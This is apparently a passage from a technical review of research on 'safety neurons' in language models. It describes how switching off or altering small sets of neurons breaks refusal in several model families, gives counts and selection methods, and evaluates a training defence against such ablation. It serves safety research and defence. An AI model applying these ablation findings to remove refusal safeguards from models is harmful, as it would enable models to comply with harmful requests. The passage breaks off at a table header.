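The keyword rates are also less stable than they look. In a second test, Herring and colleagues chose the neurons using only eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The intact Llama 3.2 1B refused 43% of requests in that test, against 90% in the main one. The smaller set of prompts can't explain the difference, although Herring and colleagues say it does, because the choice of neurons has no effect on a model with every neuron on. Something else in the set-up must have changed. Refusals fell in all eight models in both tests, so the direction of the effect is well supported even if the exact percentages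 aren't.

Li and colleagues' counts, which are based on Llama Guard 3 and human review, come closer to measuring harm. An "unsafe" label still doesn't show that an answer would be useful to anyone. Their stated rule for collecting failures for training is looser. It accepts any "unsafe or non-refusal response", so a harmless warning could count as a safety failure.

### Number, choice and model family

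The effect also depends on how many neurons are switched off. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between refusal and compliance logits on 200 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The gap fell by 2% with 10 neurons off, 40% with 20, 57% with 50 and 71% with 200. Switching off 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%. In the smaller experiment, switching off 1,000 neurons reversed the gap, and all 14 refused requests flipped to compliance.

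Li and colleagues switched off 74 times as many neurons as the 50 in the main test on Qwen3-4B, so matching results would be surprising. The number of neurons switched off may also explain why Qwen2.5-3B still refused 58 of 100 requests in Herring and colleagues' test but gave 252 unsafe responses out of 313 with roughly nine times as many neurons off.

Across models, however, the number of neurons changed does little to predict how far refusal falls. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that refusal of direct harmful requests fell by 87 points when they changed 48 units in Qwen3-VL-2B, but by 8 when they changed 100 in Qwen3.5-9B. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that suppressing one neuron can be enough to bypass refusal, though its intervention goes further than setting the neuron to zero.

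Switching off more neurons can reduce compliance. Liu and colleagues made a separate list of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a typical refusal ("I", "can", "'t", "provide"). In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the list for the third token alone produced compliance on 14 of 16 requests, while switching off all four lists produced compliance on one. A Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, with compliance on at most 6 of 16 requests for any single list and 15 for all four. The Llama results are hard to explain if every selected neuron simply adds to refusal. Some of the extra neurons may have been suppressing refusal, or switching off the larger set may have damaged the answers.

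Li and colleagues compared two ways of selecting neurons while keeping the number fixed. Besides their own selection, they picked 3,700 neurons with Wanda, a general pruning score that combines the size of weights with the activity passing through them. The Wanda selection led to 87 unsafe responses in Qwen2.5-7B and 303 in Llama 3.2 3B, while their own led to 279 in Qwen and 176 in Llama. Qwen therefore looks more fragile than Llama under their selection but less fragile under Wanda's.

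This undercuts the simplest account based on model family, in which Qwen concentrates refusal in a few places and Llama spreads it out, though other evidence fits that account. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from the weights of one layer cut refusal from 100% to 0% in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. The families may well differ in how refusal responds to particular interventions, but that doesn't mean Llama is harder to break in general. Models within a family also differ. Changing 92 units in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered refusal by only 11 points, compared with 87 points in the 2B version.

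Gemma is the clearest example of results differing between models in the same family. Liu and colleagues found that switching off the neurons they had selected lowered the refusal gap by 39% in Gemma 3 4B but had no effect on it in Gemma 2 9B or a Gemma 4 model. For Gemma 2, they suggest that an extra normalisation step after the MLP block keeps the change from affecting refusal. They also acknowledge that their usual scoring formula is inaccurate for models with this step and, unless corrected, picks out irrelevant neurons in early layers. The lack of an effect may therefore be partly due to a poor choice of neurons.

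Li, Zhang and colleagues used a different method to lower Gemma 4 31B's refusal of direct harmful requests by 27 points, as judged by GPT-4o. This result and the 62 or 210 unsafe responses from the older Gemma 7B show that Gemma models can stop refusing some harmful requests when researchers change a small set of units.

### When ablation lowers unsafe output

In some tests, the model gave fewer unsafe responses with its safety neurons off. Li and colleagues tested two vision-language models on sexual or otherwise explicit (NSFW) material and on harmful instructions written in an image.

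| Model and test | Unsafe of 313, intact | Unsafe of 313, ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, NSFW | 283 | 243 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, instructions in images | 267 | 228 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, NSFW | 212 | 169 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instructions in images | 158 | 174 |

The count fell in the three tests where the intact model already gave mostly unsafe responses, and rose in the one where about half were safe. The share of unsafe responses, $U$, depends on two things:

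$$U=(1-R)\,H$$

where $R$ is the share of requests the model refuses and $H$ is the share of the remaining responses that the judge rates unsafe. Ablation can raise $U$ by lowering $R$. It can also lower $U$ by damaging the model, because an answer that misreads the image or breaks down into nonsense may no longer count as unsafe. If a model seldom refuses, $R$ has little room to fall and the damage dominates.

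For LLaVA on the NSFW test, $U$ fell from 0.90 to 0.78. Unless ablation made the model refuse more often, $H$ must have fallen by at least 14%. The same reasoning gives a fall of at least 20% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. More frequent refusal is possible, though, since Li, Zhang and colleagues found that changing four units linked to harmful images raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on such images from 56% to 80%. Li and colleagues don't separate refusals from harmless or garbled answers, so general damage is the more likely explanation but is unproven.

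The starting refusal rate also matters in GLM-4.1V-9B. The model refused only 10% of requests in which the image alone was harmful, and changing its 51 text safety units had almost no effect on that rate. Changing the same units cut refusal of direct harmful requests from 72.5% to 7.5%.

Switching off neurons can also damage models that refuse well, but the loss of refusals hides the damage. With its neurons off, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 89% of requests, so at most 11% of its responses could have been too garbled to count as unsafe. Llama 3.2 3B gave unsafe responses to 56%, and the other 137 responses could be refusals, warnings or nonsense. When Liu and colleagues switched off 1,000 neurons in that model, it stopped refusing all 12 requests it had refused before, but about half of the texts were degraded, and one contained the string "stalkersrepresentonline". Li and colleagues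 switched off 3,700 neurons in the same model, chosen by a different method, and measured its general ability only with the neurons on.

Damage can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on the judge. Ying and colleagues deleted 10% of the MLP neurons from a specially defended Llama 3.2 1B. The attack success rate stayed below 6%, which would suggest that refusal had held, but a second model rated every output invalid. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes the reverse error. Switching off attention broadly in Qwen2.5-1.5B eliminated refusal phrases, which a keyword judge would count as complete success, but the model produced garbage for both harmful and benign requests.

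That study proposes a stricter test, which requires an intervention to turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without degrading benign answers to a similar degree. The results of Li, Zhang and colleagues come closest to passing it among those covered here. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing 105 units cut refusal of direct harmful requests from 85% to 13%, as judged by GPT-4o, while MMLU accuracy went from 56.8% to 57.0%. The same model gave fewer unsafe responses on the NSFW test after Li and colleagues switched off their much larger set.

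## Does switching a neuron off show what it does in normal use?

Ablation is a causal experiment. A researcher runs the same request with and without a set of neurons, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the replies. If the intact model refuses and the ablated one complies, the ablation caused the difference. But ablation removes the information the neurons carried about the request, replaces their activations with other values, and changes what every later layer receives. Any of these changes could have broken the refusal. If the refusal survives, the neurons may still have mattered, because other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss.

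### Choosing a replacement value

The MLP sum needs an activation for every neuron, so removing a neuron means choosing a replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways this value can do damage. Deletion removes whatever information the true activation carried about the input, and only this effect measures what the component contributes. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input like a different one, or conflict with other components and produce activations that never arose in training.

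Setting a neuron to zero can spoof, because zero may be far from the neuron's normal values. The toy neuron used earlier averages 1.2 on unsafe requests and 0.3 on safe ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.25, so zero is 4.8 standard deviations below its average on unsafe requests and 1.2 below its average on safe ones. For many neurons, setting the activation to zero raises it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B had negative activations.

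Zeroing can also make a neuron seem to detect harmful requests when it doesn't. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on every request, harmful or not. It can't help the model tell the two apart, but later layers may depend on its steady contribution, so zeroing it could break refusal. Replacing its activation with the average would change nothing, because the average is also 1.

Zero is an ordinary value for neurons that are barely active. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token and zeroed the rest. Zeroing up to 78.5% of the largest Gemma 3 model's neurons on each token raised its loss by no more than 2.9%. This applies less to safety neurons, because several localisation methods pick them for being unusually active on harmful requests. Neurons that respond to the same requests also tend to become active together, so in normal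 use thousands of them are probably never all at zero on a harmful request.

There are gentler replacements. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f^{a}(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

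Here $f(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, $f^{a}(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of inputs. In all of these methods, and in zeroing, the replacement value carries no information about the current input, so they all delete the same information. The damage from random replacement is the average of the damage from each value drawn, so it can't be less than the damage from the best constant. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

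Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives something. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference. It replaces the component's value with the value from a nearly identical sentence with different names, so it disturbs little else.

| Replacement | Damage by optimal ablation as a share of damage by this method (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
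|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about 89% of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The share is probably lower for single neurons, which are much more likely than a whole block to be near zero in normal use. Spoofing by zeros can't explain every lost refusal, because Li, Zhang and colleagues set units to their average activations on safe requests and still saw refusal collapse in several vision-language models.

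The effect of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. If $\mathcal{D}$ contained only unsafe requests, mean ablation would set the toy neuron to 1.2, its usual level on such requests, and the model would probably still refuse. Optimal ablation would fail in the same way, because replacing a signal that is the same for every input in $\mathcal{D}$ with a matching constant doesn't remove it. Using the average on safe requests, here 0.3, is deliberate spoofing. It tests whether the model would still refuse if the neuron had the value it usually takes on a harmless request, which is often more useful to know when studying refusal.

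### When something else makes up for the loss

Even an ideal replacement value doesn't make single-neuron tests reliable. Suppose a model refuses when the activations of two neurons, A and B, add up to at least 1. In one version of the model, B is a backup. A has an activation of 1 on a harmful request, and B, in a later layer, makes up any shortfall in A's activation, so B is normally at 0. In another version, the neurons are redundant, and both have an activation of 1 on a harmful request.

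| Switched off | Score with a backup (A + B) | Score with redundancy (A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Both | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In both versions the model still refuses when either neuron is off, so a researcher who counts refusals would conclude that neither matters. Measuring the score would reveal the redundant pair, because the score falls from 2 to 1, but not the backup pair, where it stays at 1 even though A produces the entire refusal in normal use. Once A is off, B looks essential, although it contributes nothing in the intact model.

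McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect, which ablation measures, also includes the changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage should spread.

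When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer contributing more. The rest came from MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's logit and lowered it less once the ablation had weakened that answer. They therefore warn against assuming that a component is unimportant because ablating it has a weak effect.

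Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without ablation, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added. This held in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction as the missing contribution instead of reversing it, mostly early in the network. They caution that such extreme changes create states that don't occur in normal use.

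A safety neuron's output vector may therefore be a poor guide to what survives to the final layer. Any score based on direct coupling, such as the signed importance that Liu and colleagues use, could be misleading as a result. Their neurons in Qwen3-4B are probably less affected, because they are in the last fifth of the network and the reversals are strongest in the first two thirds.

McGrath and colleagues studied facts and whole layers, but there is also some evidence of backups in refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) ablated features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Features are directions in the residual stream that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. Some features were inactive on a harmful request until others were ablated, and then often kept the model refusing. Ablating random active features almost never broke refusal.

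It's less clear that these dormant features are true backups. In Llama, about seven in ten of them switched on at the marker that opens every text. These models process text from left to right, so a feature can't be detecting harm at that marker in the request that follows. Such a feature may be a side effect of the ablation that happens to support refusal. Gemma provides better evidence for backups. When Prakash and colleagues amplified such features on harmless requests, the model refused to answer a question about meditation.

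### Four checks on a causal claim

Liu and colleagues combined several interventions on their 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B. All the results below except the six refusals are measurements of the gap between refusal and compliance logits at the first token.

| Check | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Switch the neurons off on harmful requests | The gap falls by 64% |
| Sufficiency | Copy their activations from a harmful request into a harmless one (patching) | Accounts for 89.5% of the gap; the model refuses all 6 harmless requests |
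| Restoration | Misspell a harmful request, then return the neurons to their original activations | 107.7% of the original gap returns |
| Random control | Switch off 50 random neurons in the same layers | The gap changes by 0.2% |

Patching can reveal a neuron's effect even when the neuron has a backup. In the toy model with a backup, switching A off changes nothing, but copying A's activation from a harmful request into a harmless one raises the score from 0 to 1 and produces a refusal. Copying B's activation correctly has no effect, since B is inactive in normal use. Patching also exposes the neuron that is always at 1, because its activation is the same on both requests and copying it changes nothing.

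The restoration result is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues had selected the neurons because their response to misspelling moves the gap, and they ran these checks on the same 16 requests they had used for the selection, so returning the neurons to their original activations was likely to restore most of the gap. The necessity result is better supported, since the gap fell almost as much on the 200 HarmBench requests.

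The random control shows that switching off 50 arbitrary neurons isn't enough. But this control is easy to pass, because a random neuron may be barely active on the request, and zeroing it would then do almost nothing. A harder control would use neurons that rank low on the localisation score but are as active as the safety neurons and have output vectors of similar length.

Even together, the four checks show only how the neurons affect the quantity measured, which here was the choice of opening word. The same ablation mostly changed how the model phrased its refusals.

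### Do the neurons' effects add up?

Scoring neurons separately assumes that their effects add. In the pair test described earlier, Liu and colleagues measured departures from this as a violation for neurons $i$ and $j$:

$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta F_{ij}-\Delta F_i-\Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}$$

$\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta F_j$ are the changes in the logit gap when each neuron is off alone, and $\Delta F_{ij}$ is the change when both are off. If we use the toy score in place of the gap, the redundant pair has a violation of 0, because switching off either neuron lowers the score by 1 and switching off both lowers it by 2. The backup pair has a violation of 1, because switching off either neuron alone has no effect. The difference of about 2% in Qwen3-4B was a mean violation of 0.022.

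This average covers only pairs from the 15 highest-ranked neurons in which at least one neuron had a measurable effect alone. The filter would discard the backup pair, so the check can't find the kind of interaction that makes single-neuron tests most misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-2B, individual effects were so small that the mean violations, between 0.74 and 1.48, were mostly noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out interactions where a behaviour is spread over many neurons. This limitation is serious for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that nearly stop refusing when researchers switch off thousands of neurons.

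They also predicted the effect of switching off larger sets by adding up the neurons' separate contributions. For Qwen3-4B, the prediction was within 9% of the measured effect, even with 1,000 neurons off. For Llama 3.2 3B, the measured effect was 11% larger than predicted with 50 neurons off and 37% larger with 1,000. The damage in Llama seems to have spread, which is the opposite of self-repair.

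Neurons can also appear to interact merely because researchers count replies. In Qwen3.5-2B, Liu and colleagues studied neurons that help the model correct users' false claims. The model made one fewer correction with one of these neurons switched off, two fewer with another switched off, and five fewer with both switched off. Liu and colleagues describe the neurons as cooperating. But the neurons' effects could simply add up and still produce these numbers if some replies were so close to the threshold that losing both neurons would flip them but losing either one would not, as in the redundant toy pair.

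### What training changed and what refusal depends on

Even if switching off a few neurons breaks refusal, safety training may not work mainly through those neurons. Lee and colleagues made a similar claim about toxic language. They proposed that DPO makes a model less toxic by turning down a few "toxic neurons", whose output vectors point towards toxic words. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained four models with DPO to avoid toxic text, then went back to each original model and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. A classifier scored the resulting text for toxicity from 0 to 1.

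| Model | Before DPO | Toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The rest of the effect came from mostly small shifts in a very large number of neurons. The shifts lowered toxicity in just over half of all MLP neurons and raised it in the others. Patching all the neurons whose shifts lowered toxicity reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and more than the whole effect in GPT-2 and Mistral. An overshoot isn't surprising, because this patch leaves out the neurons whose shifts raised toxicity.

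These percentages may not carry over to refusal, because avoiding toxic language differs from refusing a request. They also don't contradict Chen and colleagues, who restored over 90% of the safety gained in training by copying activations into 20,000 neurons. Chen and colleagues used 78 times as many neurons and chose them by how much training had changed them.

But the result does show why training can make its changes in one place while the behaviour is easiest to break in another. Slight shifts in hundreds of thousands of neurons could jointly produce a refusal signal that reaches the output through a few neurons in late layers. Switching off those few neurons would break refusal but leave nearly all of the shifts in place. An ablated model therefore differs from the model before safety training, and the two may fail on different requests.

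### Neurons with more than one job

Switching off a neuron removes all of its functions, so if safety neurons also have other functions, some ablation failures may result from losing those. This is a practical concern because about three quarters of the safety neurons in one comparison by Chen and colleagues were also among the top neurons for helpfulness.

For years the common view was that many neurons mix functions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) called such neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread such cases. He blames the confusing neurons in that vision model on its architecture and on weak interpretability tools, and reports that with a better architecture,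 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

According to inneratom-ai, Cammarata's essay also claims that about 90% of "neuron poles" in language models have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the hypothesis but includes exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes.

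Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" for two prompts that have little in common, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at Anthropic, still take the older view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where they describe neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context.

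These positions differ less for ablation than they seem to, because zeroing a neuron removes all of its functions. The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so the neuron could still have different functions in different contexts. The 90% figure applies to poles, and a neuron's two poles may have different functions.

Even a neuron with a single function may do something broader than refusal. For example, a neuron that adds the idea of illegality could contribute to refusals, legal advice and crime fiction. A broader function seems likely for at least some safety neurons, because Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. However, they studied models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours such as backdoors, not models trained to refuse.

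A researcher could check whether the ablation damaged more than refusal by giving the model harmless requests that need the same function, such as questions about whether an act is legal. If the model also answers these badly, its failures on harmful requests may reflect a weaker understanding of what is illegal more than a missing refusal mechanism. A broad test such as MMLU could easily miss such a narrow loss.

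## How do ablation failures become preference data, and what did training on them achieve?

A developer can train on an ablation failure without knowing exactly why it happened. Li and colleagues do this with a method they call dynamic routing adaptive alignment (DRAA), in which they select preference pairs and restrict which weights DPO may change. Despite its name, DRAA adds no mechanism for rerouting computation, and the finished model runs exactly as an ordinary one does.

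### Turning a failure into a pair

For each harmful request $x$, the developer generates two responses with the same sampling settings, one from the intact model and one from the same model with its safety neurons set to zero. A judge then labels both for safety. If only the intact model's response is safe, the two become a preference pair, with the safe response as the preferred $y_w$ and the unsafe one as the rejected $y_l$.

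If the intact model declines a request for fake product reviews and the ablated model writes them, the developer keeps the request. If both decline, the developer drops it because the model didn't need the neurons to refuse. If both write the reviews, there is no safe response to use as the better one.

Li and colleagues draw harmful requests from the three collections they also used to find the neurons. They mix the resulting pairs with 500 ordinary preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and keep StrongREJECT for testing. They don't report how many requests passed the filter, but their test results allow a rough guess. On StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5-7B gave 14 unsafe responses when intact and 279 when ablated, so between 265 and 279 of the 313 requests would have passed. For Gemma 7B, the number would have been 62. The same recipe may therefore produce about four times as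 many failures from one model as from another. The guess is rough because they mined pairs from other requests and chose neurons by fixed cut-offs instead of taking a fixed number of them.

Some requests could pass the filter even if ablation did nothing, because an intact model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another. A developer could check for this by generating both responses with the intact model and counting how many requests still pass. The problem is probably small for Qwen2.5-7B, but the intact Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 60 unsafe responses out of 313.

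DRAA samples only the better response from the reference model, whereas the standard DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples both from it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence for sampling the better response this way. It compares training a small language model on refusals written by people with training it on refusals that the model itself produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on its own refusals had neither effect.

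The worse response in each pair is more problematic because it comes from a damaged network. It may differ from the refusal in fluency as well as in harm, and DPO can reduce the loss by making damaged text less likely. An earlier experiment with the same filter suggests that fluency may well matter here. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) paired refusals with unsafe responses from several kinds of attack and trained a weakly aligned model, Alpaca, on the pairs. Alpaca's average rate of harmful responses on four test sets fell from about 37% to 12.2% when the unsafe responses came from a model without its refusal direction, but only to 31.4% when they came from jailbreak prompts. Chae and colleagues describe the first kind of response as fluent and the second as often theatrical.

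So failures caused by changing a model's internals can be good training data, at least for a model that starts out fairly unsafe. Differences in how many pairs passed the filter might also explain part of the gap. Chae and colleagues tested only the intact model after training, while DRAA is meant to protect a model that has lost its safety neurons.

### What the loss rewards

Li and colleagues train with LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small correction $BA$, the product of two narrow trainable matrices. At each step they set the safety neurons' gradients to zero so that DPO can't change those neurons' weights. This isn't enough for $W_{\text{down}}$, because LoRA usually starts $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero. If a neuron's entries in $A$ were frozen at random values, they would alter the neuron's output as soon as $B$ changed, so Li and colleagues start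 those entries at zero.

The safety neurons are switched off only to generate the worse responses. Every neuron is on during training, when DPO compares how likely the model is to produce each of the two responses.

Suppose that the intact model gives its refusal to write fake reviews a log-probability of −8, and gives the ablated model's reviews −95. The preference margin is the difference between the two:

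$$M=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=-8-(-95)=87$$

The DPO loss depends only on how much this margin has grown since training began, $\Delta M$. With $\beta=0.1$, it is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(0.1\,\Delta M)$$

Before training, $\Delta M=0$ and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx0.693$. If the margin grows by 10, the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1)=-\log 0.731\approx0.313$. The table shows two ways this could happen.

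| | Refusal | Fake reviews | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −8 | −95 | 87 | 0.693 |
| After, refusal more likely | −6 | −103 | 97 | 0.313 |
| After, both less likely | −14 | −111 | 97 | 0.313 |

The intact model already ranked this pair correctly, by a wide margin, so the pair records an error that the deployed model doesn't make. This will usually be true of mined pairs, because the intact model wrote the refusal and a different network wrote the other response. Refusals are also short, and short texts tend to have a higher total log-probability than long ones.

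DPO still trains on pairs that the intact model already ranks correctly. A pair's weight in the update depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, so every pair starts with the same weight, $\sigma(0)=0.5$, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. The weight falls to 0.27 after the margin has grown by 10. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely reverses a model's ranking of a pair. This matters little for the intact model, which usually ranks the mined pairs correctly already. But training needs to change the ablated model's preference, which the loss doesn't measure.

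A larger margin doesn't guarantee a refusal even in the intact model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports a DPO run, also with $\beta=0.1$, on a small Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. The scaled margin $\beta\,\Delta M$ reached 1.03, almost exactly the growth in the example above. By then the model favoured the better response in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues explain that the loss compares two particular texts, while the model's behaviour depends on which token it picks first when it writes freely. There are also a vast number of ways to comply with a request, so making one less likely may leave the total chance of complying almost unchanged.

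The last row of the table shows another risk. The refusal has become less likely, but the loss is just as low because the unsafe response has lost even more probability. Some other response must then have become more likely, and it could also be unsafe. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that DPO training intended to make Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest for pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations. An ordinary refusal and a set of fake reviews are probably different enough, but the filter can also let through pairs that may not be, such as a stock refusal and a warning about the law.

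These are reasons to judge DRAA by the trained model's responses rather than its training loss. Li and colleagues measure responses, but they also offer a proof that lowering the loss must help the ablated model.

### A proof that assumes addition

The proof divides the preference margin into a part from the safety neurons, $M_S$, and a part from everything else, $M_R$:

$$M=M_S+M_R,\qquad M^{\text{cut}}=M_R$$

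$M^{\text{cut}}$ is the margin with the safety neurons off. A small enough DPO step increases $M$. The lock keeps the safety neurons' weights fixed, so Li and colleagues treat $M_S$ as fixed as well. The whole increase must then be in $M_R$, which gives

$$\Delta M^{\text{cut}}=\Delta M_R=\Delta M>0$$

If the parts really do add up like this, every successful step also makes the safe response more favoured in the ablated model.

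Suppose that $M_S=20$ and $M_R=-15$, and that the model refuses whenever the margin is positive. The margin is 5 with the neurons on, so the model refuses, and −15 with them off, so it complies. Training then raises the intact model's margin by 10, which could happen in several ways.

| What training changes | Margin, neurons on | Margin, neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −15 |
| Other neurons add a refusal signal of their own | 15 | −5 |
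| Later neurons amplify the safety neurons' signal by half | 15 | −15 |
| Earlier layers make the safety neurons respond more strongly | 15 | −15 |

In the second row the proof holds, but the ablated model still complies. It would refuse only if the margin grew by more than 15, which corresponds to a loss below 0.201. The proof guarantees some improvement but doesn't guarantee a refusal, and the developer can't tell from the training loss how much growth is required.

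The last two rows break the proof's assumption. When later neurons amplify the old signal, the new refusal signal depends on the old neurons and disappears when they are switched off. In the final row, the lock fixes a neuron's weights but not its input. Earlier layers can therefore raise the neuron's activation by changing its input, so $M_S$ isn't constant. Both changes leave the locked weights unchanged and reduce the loss exactly as much as the independent signal does. They may even be easier to learn, because the safety neurons already respond differently to harmful requests and the rest of the network only has to amplify that difference.

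How much training relies on such shortcuts is an empirical question. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the effects of pairs of neurons in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B already departed from simple addition by about 26%, and the proof has to hold for thousands of neurons at once. The proof also applies only to small updates, while ablating thousands of neurons is a large change.

Gao and colleagues avoid the assumption by training the ablated model directly. On each harmful request they run the model twice, once normally and once with the selected neurons at zero, and train both versions to give a fixed refusal, $y_{\text{ref}}$. The second run adds the loss

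$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{abl}}=-\log\pi_\theta^{-S}(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta^{-S}$ is the model with the neurons off. They add a penalty that keeps the two versions' outputs close together. Amplifying the old neurons does nothing to reduce $\mathcal{L}^{\text{abl}}$, because those neurons contribute nothing in this run. Gao and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse only with its neurons on would strengthen the neurons that already carry refusal. The lock in DRAA blocks the most direct way of doing that, which is to change the neurons' own weights, but it leaves the indirect ways open.

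### Results under the same kind of ablation

To test DRAA, Li and colleagues recomputed the two activation scores on each trained model and switched off the roughly 3,700 neurons that now ranked highest. This attack is harder to withstand than one that reuses the neurons found before training. They switched off the same number of neurons in every model, which is 0.7% of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8% in Llama 3.2 1B.

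They compared DRAA with ordinary safety training and with SafeNeuron, which freezes safety neurons but trains on general safety preferences. All the trained models were trained on data from the same sources. The table shows the number of unsafe responses to the 313 StrongREJECT requests with the safety neurons switched off.

| Model | No added defence | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | DRAA |
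|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 203 | 151 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 210 | 131 | 114 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Llama 8B | 221 | 142 | 54 | 11 |
| Gemma 7B | 62 | 23 | 23 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 22 |

DRAA has the lowest count in every row, and for most models the difference is far too large to be chance. Its advantage is almost entirely in the ablated models. With their safety neurons on, the DRAA models gave at most three unsafe responses each, but ordinary safety training and SafeNeuron did nearly as well.

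DRAA's advantage varies widely between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training hardly helped, and DRAA removed most of the remaining failures. On Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary safety training had already reduced failures from 176 to 22, and the further fall to 12 with DRAA is small enough to be chance. The Gemma results may contain a copying error, because the two comparison methods have identical counts in all four conditions that Li and colleagues tested, which would be a strange coincidence for two differently trained models.

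On harmful instructions written in an image, DRAA outperformed SafeNeuron by much more in one vision-language model than in another. With its safety neurons switched off, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 5 unsafe responses after DRAA and 106 after SafeNeuron. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 187 after DRAA, 223 after SafeNeuron and 228 with no added defence.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unsafe of 313 | Neurons on | Neurons off |
|---|---|---|
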